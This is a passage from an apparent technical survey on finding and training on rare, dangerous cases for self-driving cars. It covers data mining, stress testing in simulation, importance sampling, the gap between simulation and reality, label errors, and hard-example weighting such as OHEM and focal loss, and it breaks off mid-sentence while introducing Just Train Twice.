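Two simple filters thus nearly doubled the ensemble's yield. The objects with the highest rarity scores in the whole dataset included loading ramps, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and, as in the motorway study, some labelling errors.

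People then labelled the selected tracks, while software labelled everything else. The resulting detector performed 31% better on rare vehicles than one trained on the same fully labelled tenth with only software labels for the rest. With a budget of 6% instead of 3%, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels, for both ordinary and large vehicles.

Jiang and colleagues tested two selection methods that used the correct labels, which no developer has in practice. The first chose tracks on which the detector was wrong or unsure, but it mostly picked difficult objects that did not help the detector improve. The second chose the vehicles with the greatest true length, which improved detection of large vehicles but not of ordinary ones. Choosing by density did better overall because length is only one way in which a vehicle can be unusual.

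The group also measured rarity mainly by length, so the results are weaker evidence about vehicles that are unusual in other ways. Both methods score only objects that a detector has found. The five detectors still disagree about a person whom only one of them finds, but a person whom all five miss gets no score.

### Search by description

A developer who knows what to look for can search recordings for it directly. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) tests such searches with 10,000 descriptions for 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds each. A search program has to determine whether the described event occurs in a recording and, if so, when it happens and which objects are involved.

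Their best method has a language model write a short program for each description. It combines ready-made functions that operate on the tracks of detected objects. For "vehicle turning left through the car's path", the program might do this:

```
vehicles = all tracks of class "vehicle"
turning  = vehicles, at times when they turn left
result   = turning, at times when they cross the car's path
```

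This scored 50.1 out of 100 for finding the right objects at the right times. Using the image-and-text model CLIP to compare the description with pictures of each object scored 17.2, slightly worse than the 19.2 for returning every object of the type mentioned. A single picture of a car can't show whether it is overtaking.

The comparison makes the winner look somewhat better than it is. Davidson and colleagues created many of the descriptions by having a language model combine the same kind of functions into programs and then put those programs into words, so the search program often only had to reverse that step. The functions also did not cover weather or lighting, and the method failed on descriptions that mentioned them. With perfect tracks instead of detected ones, the score rose only to 64.8, so much of the remaining error came from the programs. The best entry in a 2025 public competition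 scored 53.4.

Later systems try to fix these weaknesses. *SMc2f* (2026) searches in stages, from coarse to fine. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds functions that query a vision-language model about details that tracks don't show, such as a wet road or an object someone is carrying. The system also runs each program on real recordings and has the language model correct it if the results look wrong. Typical mistakes are swapping the two objects in a relation, choosing the wrong type of object and setting a limit so strict that nothing passes.

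On validation data, these changes raised the score from 22.1 to 35.0, and better functions contributed the most. In the 2026 competition, the system scored 36.4 and the winner scored 38.5. Newer language models will probably write better programs, but those programs still cannot retrieve a pedestrian who is missing from the tracks.

Speed is another limit. The 1,000 recordings contain only about four hours of driving, and Davidson and colleagues considered their method too slow for real-world use. A developer with millions of miles of recorded driving would first have to narrow them down with a faster method.

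### Mining for end-to-end models

An end-to-end model outputs a path rather than a list of objects, so the developer needs whole situations in which choosing a path is difficult. Waymo built a public dataset of such situations, and its search of 6.4 million miles tested the method it used. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 categories. For most categories, Waymo applied rules to labels its software had already generated, for example to find pedestrians crossing in poor visibility. For one category, it used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects.

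Xu and colleagues also had Gemini rate how rare the scenes in several datasets were, and their own dataset scored much higher than the others. The rating was not fully independent, because Gemini had helped select some of the scenes in their dataset.

The recorded path is only one acceptable way to drive through such a scene, so human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A model that stays close to a rated path gets that path's score, and its score falls as it moves away. One competition entry came very close to the recorded paths on average but scored well below most others on this measure. By November 2025, the best published entry had reached 7.99. Training on the mined segments raised a simple baseline model's score only from 7.14 to 7.22 on Waymo's internal test.

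A planner's uncertainty turns out to be a poor guide to useful clips. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, most of them at NVIDIA, trained a planner on 1,000 clips of ten seconds and then added 4,000 more from a pool of 31,539. They measured the result with a score that combines nine criteria, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress:

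| How the 4,000 clips were chosen | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No clips added | 72.0 |
| Highest entropy | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| Most varied features | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC, the group's own method | 84.3 |

Selecting the new data by entropy lost most of the benefit of adding it. NVIDIA's earlier trial had the opposite result for detectors, probably because detection has one right answer. A planner's entropy may be high simply because two actions are acceptable, such as passing a parked van now or waiting a moment.

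MOSAIC works by estimating how quickly each kind of data stops being useful. The group divided the pool by city and trained on small samples from each, then fitted a curve for the improvement from *n* clips:

$$\Delta U(n)=a\left(1-e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

Here *a* is the most that a city's clips can contribute, and τ determines how soon the benefit levels off. The method takes each clip from the city with the largest predicted gain. Suppose city A has *a* = 4 and τ = 300, while city B has *a* = 8 and τ = 2,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.013 points and the first from B only 0.004, so the method starts with A. After about 360 clips, the next one from A would add less than the first from B, so the method switches to B. In the experiment, the method began with Boston and Singapore and later took mostly clips from Pittsburgh.

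On a second dataset, the group tried adding the clips on which the planner drove worst. This worked about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips and then fell behind. The worst clips may repeat the same few problems.

MOSAIC matched the result of random selection with 82% fewer clips, not counting the trial runs. But it selects clips that raise the score on a particular validation set. If that set contains no flooded roads, the score doesn't measure whether clips of flooded roads teach the planner to handle them.

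A clip's value also changes with the model. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that difficult scenarios become less useful as the model learns them, while others become more important. A developer therefore has to score its stored recordings again after retraining, which takes a lot of computation for a large fleet.

### Errors that raise no flag

If every model in an ensemble is 98% sure that nobody is behind the plywood, entropy and disagreement are both low. Density scores and searches through object tracks work only on detected objects. If the man has already stepped out of the car's path, nobody brakes either. All four families of methods can therefore miss the same dangerous error, and adding more models of the same kind may not help. The five detectors in Waymo's experiment had the same design and training setup apart from their random starting values,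 so they could easily share a gap in their data.

To find such errors, the developer needs evidence that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as data from another sensor. If a camera model detects nothing on a stretch of road where the lidar records a solid surface two metres high, software can flag the mismatch. The software has to compare the two signals before a single network merges them, because that network may learn to ignore the lidar in the same situations. The comparison may still miss errors in heavy fog, which can affect both sensors at once. A company whose cars rely on cameras alone could fit lidar to a few test vehicles to make this comparison.

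Later frames often show objects that were hard to recognise in earlier ones. If the man puts down the plywood and the detector recognises him from eight metres away, offline software can track him backwards through the recording and mark every earlier frame in which the car missed him. Cao and colleagues use backward tracking to recover the missing beginnings of tracks. A developer can use the same technique to compare what the car detected at the time with what the whole recording shows. The method fails if the detector never recognises the man, even at close range.

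People can report such a case without knowing anything about the model. In one of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues show, the driver intervened because the car did not leave enough room for a sanitation worker entering its path. The driver could see the problem no matter how confident the model was. Riders, residents and police officers can also report problems, but only if they notice them and take the trouble to do so.

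That leaves random audits, in which people watch recordings that no method has flagged. They are the only one of these checks that can estimate how much the search misses. Waymo's search rejected about 6.38 million miles. Suppose that reviewers watched 1,000 of those miles, chosen at random, and found no rare situations. With 95% confidence, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, because

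$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

That would be about 19,000 miles, or nine times what the search had kept. To show that the search had kept at least half of the rare miles, the reviewers would have to watch about 9,300 random miles without finding a rare one. At 25 mph, this would take one person a little over nine weeks, which is a small amount of work for a large company. But an audit of that size would almost certainly find no examples of a situation that occurs once in a million miles.

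Some events are missing from the recordings altogether. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that driving data consists almost entirely of encounters that ended safely. It reports that this bias makes world models, which predict how a traffic scene will develop, fail systematically in dangerous situations. A developer may find thousands of recordings in which a pedestrian steps back soon enough to avoid a car, but hardly any in which the pedestrian fails to do so. Many researchers therefore create dangerous versions of such encounters artificially.

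## Searching for failures in simulation

Dangerous encounters are too rare for developers to wait for them on the road. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, notes that human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, while a truck covers at most 100,000 miles a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks would have about one fatal crash a year. Nobody can ethically stage these crashes in real traffic, and by the time the fleet has had a few, the developer will have replaced the software several times.

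Simulated miles are cheap, but random simulated driving is almost as uneventful as real driving. If a run ends in a crash with probability *p*, estimating *p* with a relative error of ε takes about

$$n\approx\frac{1-p}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For a probability of 0.001 and an error of 1%, that is ten million, the figure given in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). Developers therefore steer the simulator towards danger. Often the simulator only gives the planner a list of objects with positions and speeds. To test perception as well, it has to produce camera images and lidar points, which are much harder to get right.

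### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, began as a way of testing collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t}P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where the *s* are the states of the simulated world, the *a* are the disturbances and *E* is the set of crashes.

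Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. For each pedestrian, the search chooses six numbers at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. It works like this:

1. Reset the simulator.
2. Choose the disturbances and advance the simulation by one step.
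3. Deduct points according to how abnormal the disturbances were.
4. Repeat until the car crashes or time runs out. If there was no crash, deduct another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.
5. Adjust the choices to lose fewer points, and start again.

With the distance penalty, a near miss scores better than a wide one, so the search can improve before it finds its first crash. The penalty also requires no access to the driving software's internals.

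The search found crashes in which pedestrians moved quickly from the kerb and hit the car from the side, because the simple driving model under test ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues knew about this flaw, so the experiment showed that AST can find a weakness, but not that it can find a subtle one.

"Most likely" is also only approximate. The penalty for each step is ln(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far the disturbance is from normal, in standard deviations. Five disturbances of one standard deviation add up to a penalty of 3.5, while a single disturbance of five standard deviations gets only 1.8. Under a bell curve, though, the single large disturbance is about 22,000 times less likely than the five small ones.

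Many of the crashes that AST finds are useless to an engineer. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran AST on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved into the car, so no change to the software could have helped.

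They tried two remedies. First, they rewarded failures that differed from those already found. The 25 failures then included four in which the first car braked too little for a pedestrian and six in which the second car followed too closely, but the pedestrian still caused the other 15. Second, in tests with one car and one pedestrian, they counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These rules, from Mobileye, define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time.

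But a rule about fault can discard crashes that an engineer would want to see. Corso and colleagues used only the rules on keeping and restoring distance. Under those rules, a car that passes a parked van at 30 mph and brakes hard as soon as a cyclist appears may count as having behaved properly, even though it should have slowed down earlier.

### A test on a commercial truck

Most such studies use simple driving models that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The truck developer Torc Robotics funded the study. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search can change only where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. At 50 metres, the error in perceived position along the road has a standard deviation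 of two metres.

Random errors produced no collision in 2,000 runs. A trained AST search caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but the collisions were all much alike and required very unlikely errors. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, repeatedly trains a generative model on the error sequences that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more informative because they were more varied and required much more likely errors.

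Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², more than the truck could manage. They attributed the other five to the planner. This criterion can be too lenient, because a planner that reacts late also needs more braking than the truck has.

*How Do We Fail?* (2022) uses AST to remove lidar points, as bad weather might, until the system makes a serious error. It found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by random search. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) introduces a version that looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. The test case was again an aircraft system, but a developer could use the same method to search directly for regressions between an old and a new release.

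### Importance sampling

AST does not estimate how often crashes would happen in real traffic. Importance sampling does. The simulator draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, and each crash then counts for correspondingly less. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash probability after *n* runs is

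$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{crash in }x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and that the car crashes in a tenth of the tight ones but handles all the others. The true crash probability is then 1 in 100,000 per cut-in, and a developer who simulates 10,000 ordinary cut-ins will probably see no crash. If the simulator makes half of the cut-ins tight, about 500 of the 10,000 runs end in a crash. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

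$$\hat P=\frac{500\times 0.0002}{10{,}000}=0.00001$$

which is correct. The relative error is about 4.4%, and ordinary simulation would need about 53 million runs to match it.

The method works less well for failures that nobody expects. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million of the cut-ins that aren't tight, which adds about 10% to the true risk. The 5,000 runs with such cut-ins would almost certainly include no crash of this kind, so the estimate would be slightly too low. In about one experiment in 200, however, one such crash would occur and, with a weight of 2, raise the estimate to about 19 times the true value. These errors cancel out over many experiments, but a developer usually runs only one.

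To compute the weights, the developer also needs to know how common tight cut-ins are. If it overestimates their frequency by a factor of two, the crash estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

An early application, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), skewed the movements of a vehicle changing lanes in front of the car. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) points out that a perfect *q* would remove all random error from the estimate, but choosing it would require already knowing the answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating probabilities partly because nobody can fully define correct driving. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry behind it.

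### Dense reinforcement learning

In the cut-in example, the developer already knew which scenarios to draw more often, but when many vehicles make decisions ten times a second, nobody can write a good *q* by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose *q*.

Background vehicles behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The simulator records how much more likely the network made each manoeuvre than it would be in normal traffic, and uses this to weight any crash that follows.

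Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible because so few moments affect whether a crash happens, a problem Liu and Feng later described as the curse of rarity. The group therefore estimated at each moment how likely a crash was within about a second, discarded the moments without that danger, and joined the rest together. This removed 99.3% of the time steps in that task, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

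On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rate and the rates for different types of crash matched those from 234 million runs in normal simulated traffic.

| Setting | Tests needed in normal traffic | Tests needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
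| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These figures are for an estimate accurate to within about 30%. In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty track while its software received data on simulated vehicles as if they were there. The largest speed-ups are calculated, because nobody drove 25 million track tests for comparison. The counts also exclude the work of training the simulated traffic.

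The estimates are accurate for the simulated traffic, but not necessarily for real roads. Feng and colleagues mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles and left factors such as weather to later work, so their network could find a dangerous cut-in but not a flooded street.

### Editing recorded traffic

Another approach takes a recorded scene and changes one other vehicle's path until it threatens the automated car. Suppose a van passed three metres from the car. Software can calculate how a small change in the van's steering or speed at each moment would affect that distance, make the changes that reduce it most, and repeat.

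KING, by Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), uses the equations of vehicle motion to calculate how changes to other vehicles' paths affect the risk of a crash. STRIVE, by Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2022), changes these paths within a learned model of traffic to keep them plausible, then checks whether the car could have avoided the crash. CAT, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), picks a dangerous path from the plausible paths generated by a prediction model, and repeats this as the driving model learns.

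A van that was 60 metres from the car in a recording may have to swerve unrealistically to hit it in simulation. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes generating the scenario backwards from the moment of collision. *CCFM* (2026) lets the user choose a type of collision and corrects the generated movements towards it while keeping the driving plausible.

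A plausible path can still leave the car no way out. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, compared generators in two steps. First, the car followed its recorded path without reacting, and they counted collisions. Then a planner that could react drove the car, and they counted how many scenarios it solved. These are the results for 1,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion data:

| Generator | Collisions with a car that does not react | Scenarios solved by a reacting planner |
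|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR without its feasibility filter | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |

SaFeR chooses the other vehicle's next movement from the 20 that a traffic model ranks as most likely. It filters these with a network that estimates whether the car being tested could still avoid a crash if it drove as well as possible. If a movement would make a crash inevitable, SaFeR is much less likely to choose it. Choosing from 100 movements instead of 20 produced slightly more collisions but made the driving much less realistic.

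Cui and colleagues conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are unavoidable. That goes too far, because a single planner failed to avoid them and a better one might succeed. SaFeR also had an advantage, because its filter was trained partly on drives by the same planner. The collisions in the first step aren't failures of a driving system, since they involve a car that cannot react. A developer most wants scenarios that its own planner fails and a better driver would handle, and neither column counts those.

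*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a simpler filter. One language model writes crash scenarios, and a stronger one redirects it when the search stalls. About 91% of the scenarios ended in a crash. The filter counts a crash as avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side or enough clear road ahead to stop (about 15 metres at 30 mph). By this rule, around 60% of the crashes were avoidable, with the share ranging from 40% to 80% depending on how the simulated car chose its speed. The rule could count a crash with a hidden cyclist as avoidable because the road was clear a second earlier, when the car had no visible reason to brake, while the fault rule could excuse the car.

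Searching only for the most dangerous scenarios also misses some failures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that some of the eight autopilots it tested crashed in situations that were not among the most critical. End-to-end systems did this far more often than modular ones. A search designed on the assumption that failures become steadily more common as gaps get smaller will miss such cases.

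### Variations on one real event

Suppose the robotaxi has recorded the scene in which it braked late for the man with the sheet of plywood. The developer can rebuild the scene in a simulator and change the man's walking speed, the moment he steps out, the size of the board, the car's speed, the light and the rain. Five values for each of these six attributes give 15,625 versions of the event. The developer can run them to find out whether, for example, the car brakes late only at dusk or whenever the board covers the man's legs, and can also use them as training examples.

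Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car. They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which values can be ranges instead of fixed numbers:

```
pedestrian starts     7 to 15 s after the car
walks                 4 to 7 m
then hesitates for    1 to 3 s
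```

Of the 1,294 simulated versions, about 2% brought the car and the pedestrian dangerously close. The dangerous combinations followed no simple pattern, so a tester trying a few combinations by hand could easily have missed them.

All the versions stay within ranges that someone chose. Fremont and colleagues' program could not have generated a pedestrian carrying a sheet of plywood. A developer who has tested 15,625 versions of one encounter has still tested only one kind of encounter, which covers little of the heavy tail of rare situations.

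Software can also vary the sensor data from a real scene by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions from recordings. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes tools that do this, add new weather and lighting, and then let the driving software control a car in the reconstructed scene. But the images break down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the sensors recorded no views from there (Waymo, 2026).

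### Generative world models

A generative world model, a large network trained on video, can fill in the missing views. It produces the next images from the previous ones and the car's actions. It can also produce scenes that no car has recorded.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose model Genie 3. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a *T. rex*. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

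The videos show that the model can produce such scenes. Waymo calls the simulation "hyper-realistic" but gives no measurements of whether its driving software reacts to a generated elephant as it would to a real one. For many of these scenes, nobody could make that comparison because no real recording exists. One example shows a flooded street and was published about two months before a Waymo car drove into a real flood in San Antonio. Waymo does not say whether it had tested its driving software in such scenes. Even a perfect image of a flood would have been useful only if the test had also specified that the car must stop.

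The British company Wayve has published more about how its models work than about how well their results match reality. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video from several cameras, for both common and rare scenes. According to EVMagz, its successor GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data. Autonomous Vehicle International reports two claims for which Wayve is the only source: that tests in GAIA-3 closely match real driving results, and that the share of rejected synthetic tests has fallen fivefold.

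NVIDIA has made more of its work available for others to check, including the code and weights of OmniDreams and the open-source simulator AlpaSim. OmniDreams is a world model that runs in real time, so driving software can control the car while the model generates the scene. NVIDIA says AlpaSim is realistic enough to improve estimates from real driving, based on the method in *Sim2Val* (2025).

That method can work even if the simulator is inaccurate. The developer runs the same cases in reality and in simulation, measures how closely the results correlate, and then uses many more simulated runs to reduce the random error in the real average. With a correlation of 0.8 and plentiful simulation, the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 36% of its original value, which is like having 2.8 times as many real tests. If there is no correlation, simulation does not reduce the variance. For crashes, the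 developer would have very few real cases for measuring the correlation.

### From the simulator to the test track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes between false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't occur in reality, and false confidence, which arises when the simulator misses real failures. An automatic search makes false alarms more common because it looks for crashes regardless of their cause. If a simulator error causes a crash in one scenario in 1,000, and a real weakness in the driving system causes one in 10,000, a search that finds both equally easily will return ten false alarms for every real failure.

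Fremont and colleagues measured both kinds of error by taking seven of their simulated cases to a test track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs. The simulator was clearly useful, since only about 2% of the simulated cases were unsafe, while most track runs of the unsafe cases chosen for testing were also unsafe. But eight runs of two cases are too few to establish a general rate. Even if the runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

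The one unsafe run of a supposedly safe case is more worrying. In simulation, the centres of the car and the pedestrian never came closer than 5.85 metres, but on the track the distance fell to 1.94 metres. Two more runs of the same case were safe. Some of the difference came from the track equipment, because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The software also behaved differently in repeated simulations of an identical case. Setting up the track tests took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day. At that rate, few developers can use track tests to check thousands of cases that passed in simulation.

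Perception tests seem to transfer less well. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared virtual and physical tests and found that deliberately altered images fooled driving networks much more easily in simulation. These failures did not correlate with real ones, and the simulator overestimated their number. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small vehicle with a camera and lidar to compare pure simulation, two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and fully real tests. Some failures did not carry over between settings.

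Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judge a simulator by its purpose. A simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because shadows, lighting and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. One participant added that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the car's computer. A simulation that runs the original model on a large server can therefore miss a failure even if its images are perfect.

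## Putting hard samples into training

Suppose the developer now has 1,000 clips of people behind large flat objects, some from driving logs and some from simulation. Before training on them, it has to label them, remove near-duplicates and decide how heavily to weight them. It also has to choose whether to retrain the model from scratch or continue training from its current parameters.

### Labels and their errors

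For a detector, the label is a box around each object and a class such as "pedestrian". Annotators may disagree about whether the box around the man with the sheet of plywood should include the board. For a planner, the label is a path. The recorded path is a poor label here because the car braked late, and a model that imitates it would learn to brake late too.

Software writes most labels, but it is a bad choice for clips mined as hard samples. If it misses a man in the street, the training set will record the street as empty, and training will reinforce the error. People therefore need to label these clips, or at least check the software's labels.

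People make mistakes too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators go through four public image collections again, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, drew a box around each, and then at least 11 people judged its class. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and by 60% in KITTI, though KITTI's original annotators had deliberately left some regions unlabelled. These are the errors among objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly clear, as a share of all original labels:

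| Error | KITTI | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Badly placed box | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Unlabelled objects are especially harmful because a detector usually learns to treat everything outside the boxes as background, so it learns to ignore pedestrians when they are unlabelled. Careful relabelling reduces the problem without eliminating it. When experts checked a sample of KITTI images, they found the original labels missed 42% of visible objects and the new labels missed 12%.

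Boxes in lidar data can also be misplaced because objects move during a scan. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 m/s moves three metres in that time. Annotators fit each box to the laser points, but the dataset gives every box in the scan the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place and corrected them by requiring each object to follow a physically possible path that also fits the laser points. The error hardly matters for a man walking at 1.5 m/s, who moves 15 centimetres during a scan, but it grows with speed, so it matters much more to a developer extending its ODD from city streets to motorways.

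Software can help find bad labels. The method in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compares a detector's output with the existing labels, ranks the disagreements by how likely they are to be labelling errors, and has several people check each one. But Penquitt and colleagues found that current methods of this kind do well on artificial errors and struggle with real ones. The method would also overlook a missing label for the man behind the plywood if the detector didn't detect him.

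### Near-copies

If the man is in view for four seconds, a camera that takes ten images a second produces 40 almost identical pictures. Keeping them all gives him 40 times the weight of someone who appears in one image. Dimlioglu and colleagues mention an earlier method that compares images by their features in the image-and-text model CLIP. If two images have the feature vectors *a* and *b*, their similarity is

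$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

and software removes one of them if this is close to 1.

Two similar images can require different actions, as with a pedestrian leaning on a fixed stop sign and a worker holding one up. Removing either image would take away the contrast the model has to learn. A safer rule is to remove an image only if its label also matches the other image's label.

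Ordinary driving is even more repetitive. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a random sample of Waymo's recordings. In about half of them, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

### The share of hard samples

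The developer can give each example a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* in the average loss:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on example *i*. Oversampling, which means showing an example *w<sub>i</sub>* times as often, has the same effect on average.

Suppose only ten of a million training examples show people behind large objects. For these to make up 1% of training, each needs a weight of about 1,000. Each pass through the data would show the model each of the ten pictures about 1,000 times, and it might memorise details such as jackets and street corners. If mining has found 1,000 different examples, a weight of about 10 is enough. Finding more examples is therefore usually better than repeating the few that exist.

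No general formula gives the best share. A developer has to try several and measure both the hard cases and ordinary driving on held-out data. (A large share also shifts the probabilities that the model predicts, as the next section explains.)

### Hard example mining during training

Fixed weights can't account for an example that is hard at the start of training and easy later. In the 1990s, researchers training face detectors dealt with this by repeatedly training a detector, running it on more pictures, and adding its false alarms to the training set as background examples. They needed to select examples because a detector that scans a whole image may examine 100,000 pieces of background for every object.

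Modern networks learn in hundreds of thousands of small steps, and long pauses to search for false alarms would slow them down. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, moved the search into each training step:

1. Take two images, which together contain about 4,000 candidate regions.
2. Run the detector on all the regions and calculate the loss for each.
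3. Where regions overlap heavily, keep only the one with the highest loss.
4. Update the model using the 128 remaining regions with the highest losses.

If *H* is the set of selected regions and *B* is their number, the loss for the step is

$$L_{\text{OHEM}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\in H}\ell_i,\qquad B=128$$

In effect, about 3% of the regions get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. On a standard set of everyday photographs, this raised the average precision of a small network by 2.4 points over the usual hand-written sampling rules. It also removed the need to set a fixed ratio of objects to background. If training neglects a class, its losses rise until the method selects that class again.

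### Focal loss

Focal loss keeps all the regions but reduces the loss of the easy ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, defined it as

$$FL(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. With γ = 2, the value that worked best in their experiments, it gives:

| Probability of the labelled answer | Ordinary loss | Share kept | Focal loss |
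|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 25% | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 81% | 1.865 |

Suppose an image has 100,000 background regions, each with a *p* of 0.9, and ten regions showing a pedestrian, each with a *p* of 0.1. The pedestrian regions contribute 0.2% of the total under the ordinary loss and 15% under focal loss.

In tests on everyday photographs, average precision rose from 31.1 with class-weighted ordinary loss to 34.0 with focal loss at γ = 2, then fell to 32.2 at γ = 5. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining. The comparison suited focal loss because Lin and colleagues had developed it for this kind of detector, which examines all regions in one pass. Shrivastava and colleagues had designed online hard example mining for detectors whose first stage discards most of the background.

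Both studies show how to stop easy background from dominating training. They provide less evidence about edge cases, because their test scores average over common classes such as cars and people. A detector could gain three points on such a test and still miss every person carrying a large board.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a simpler method for groups of examples that a model neglects. They trained a first model for a limited time and collected the set *E* of training examples that it got wrong. They then trained a second model in which each of those examples counted λ times:

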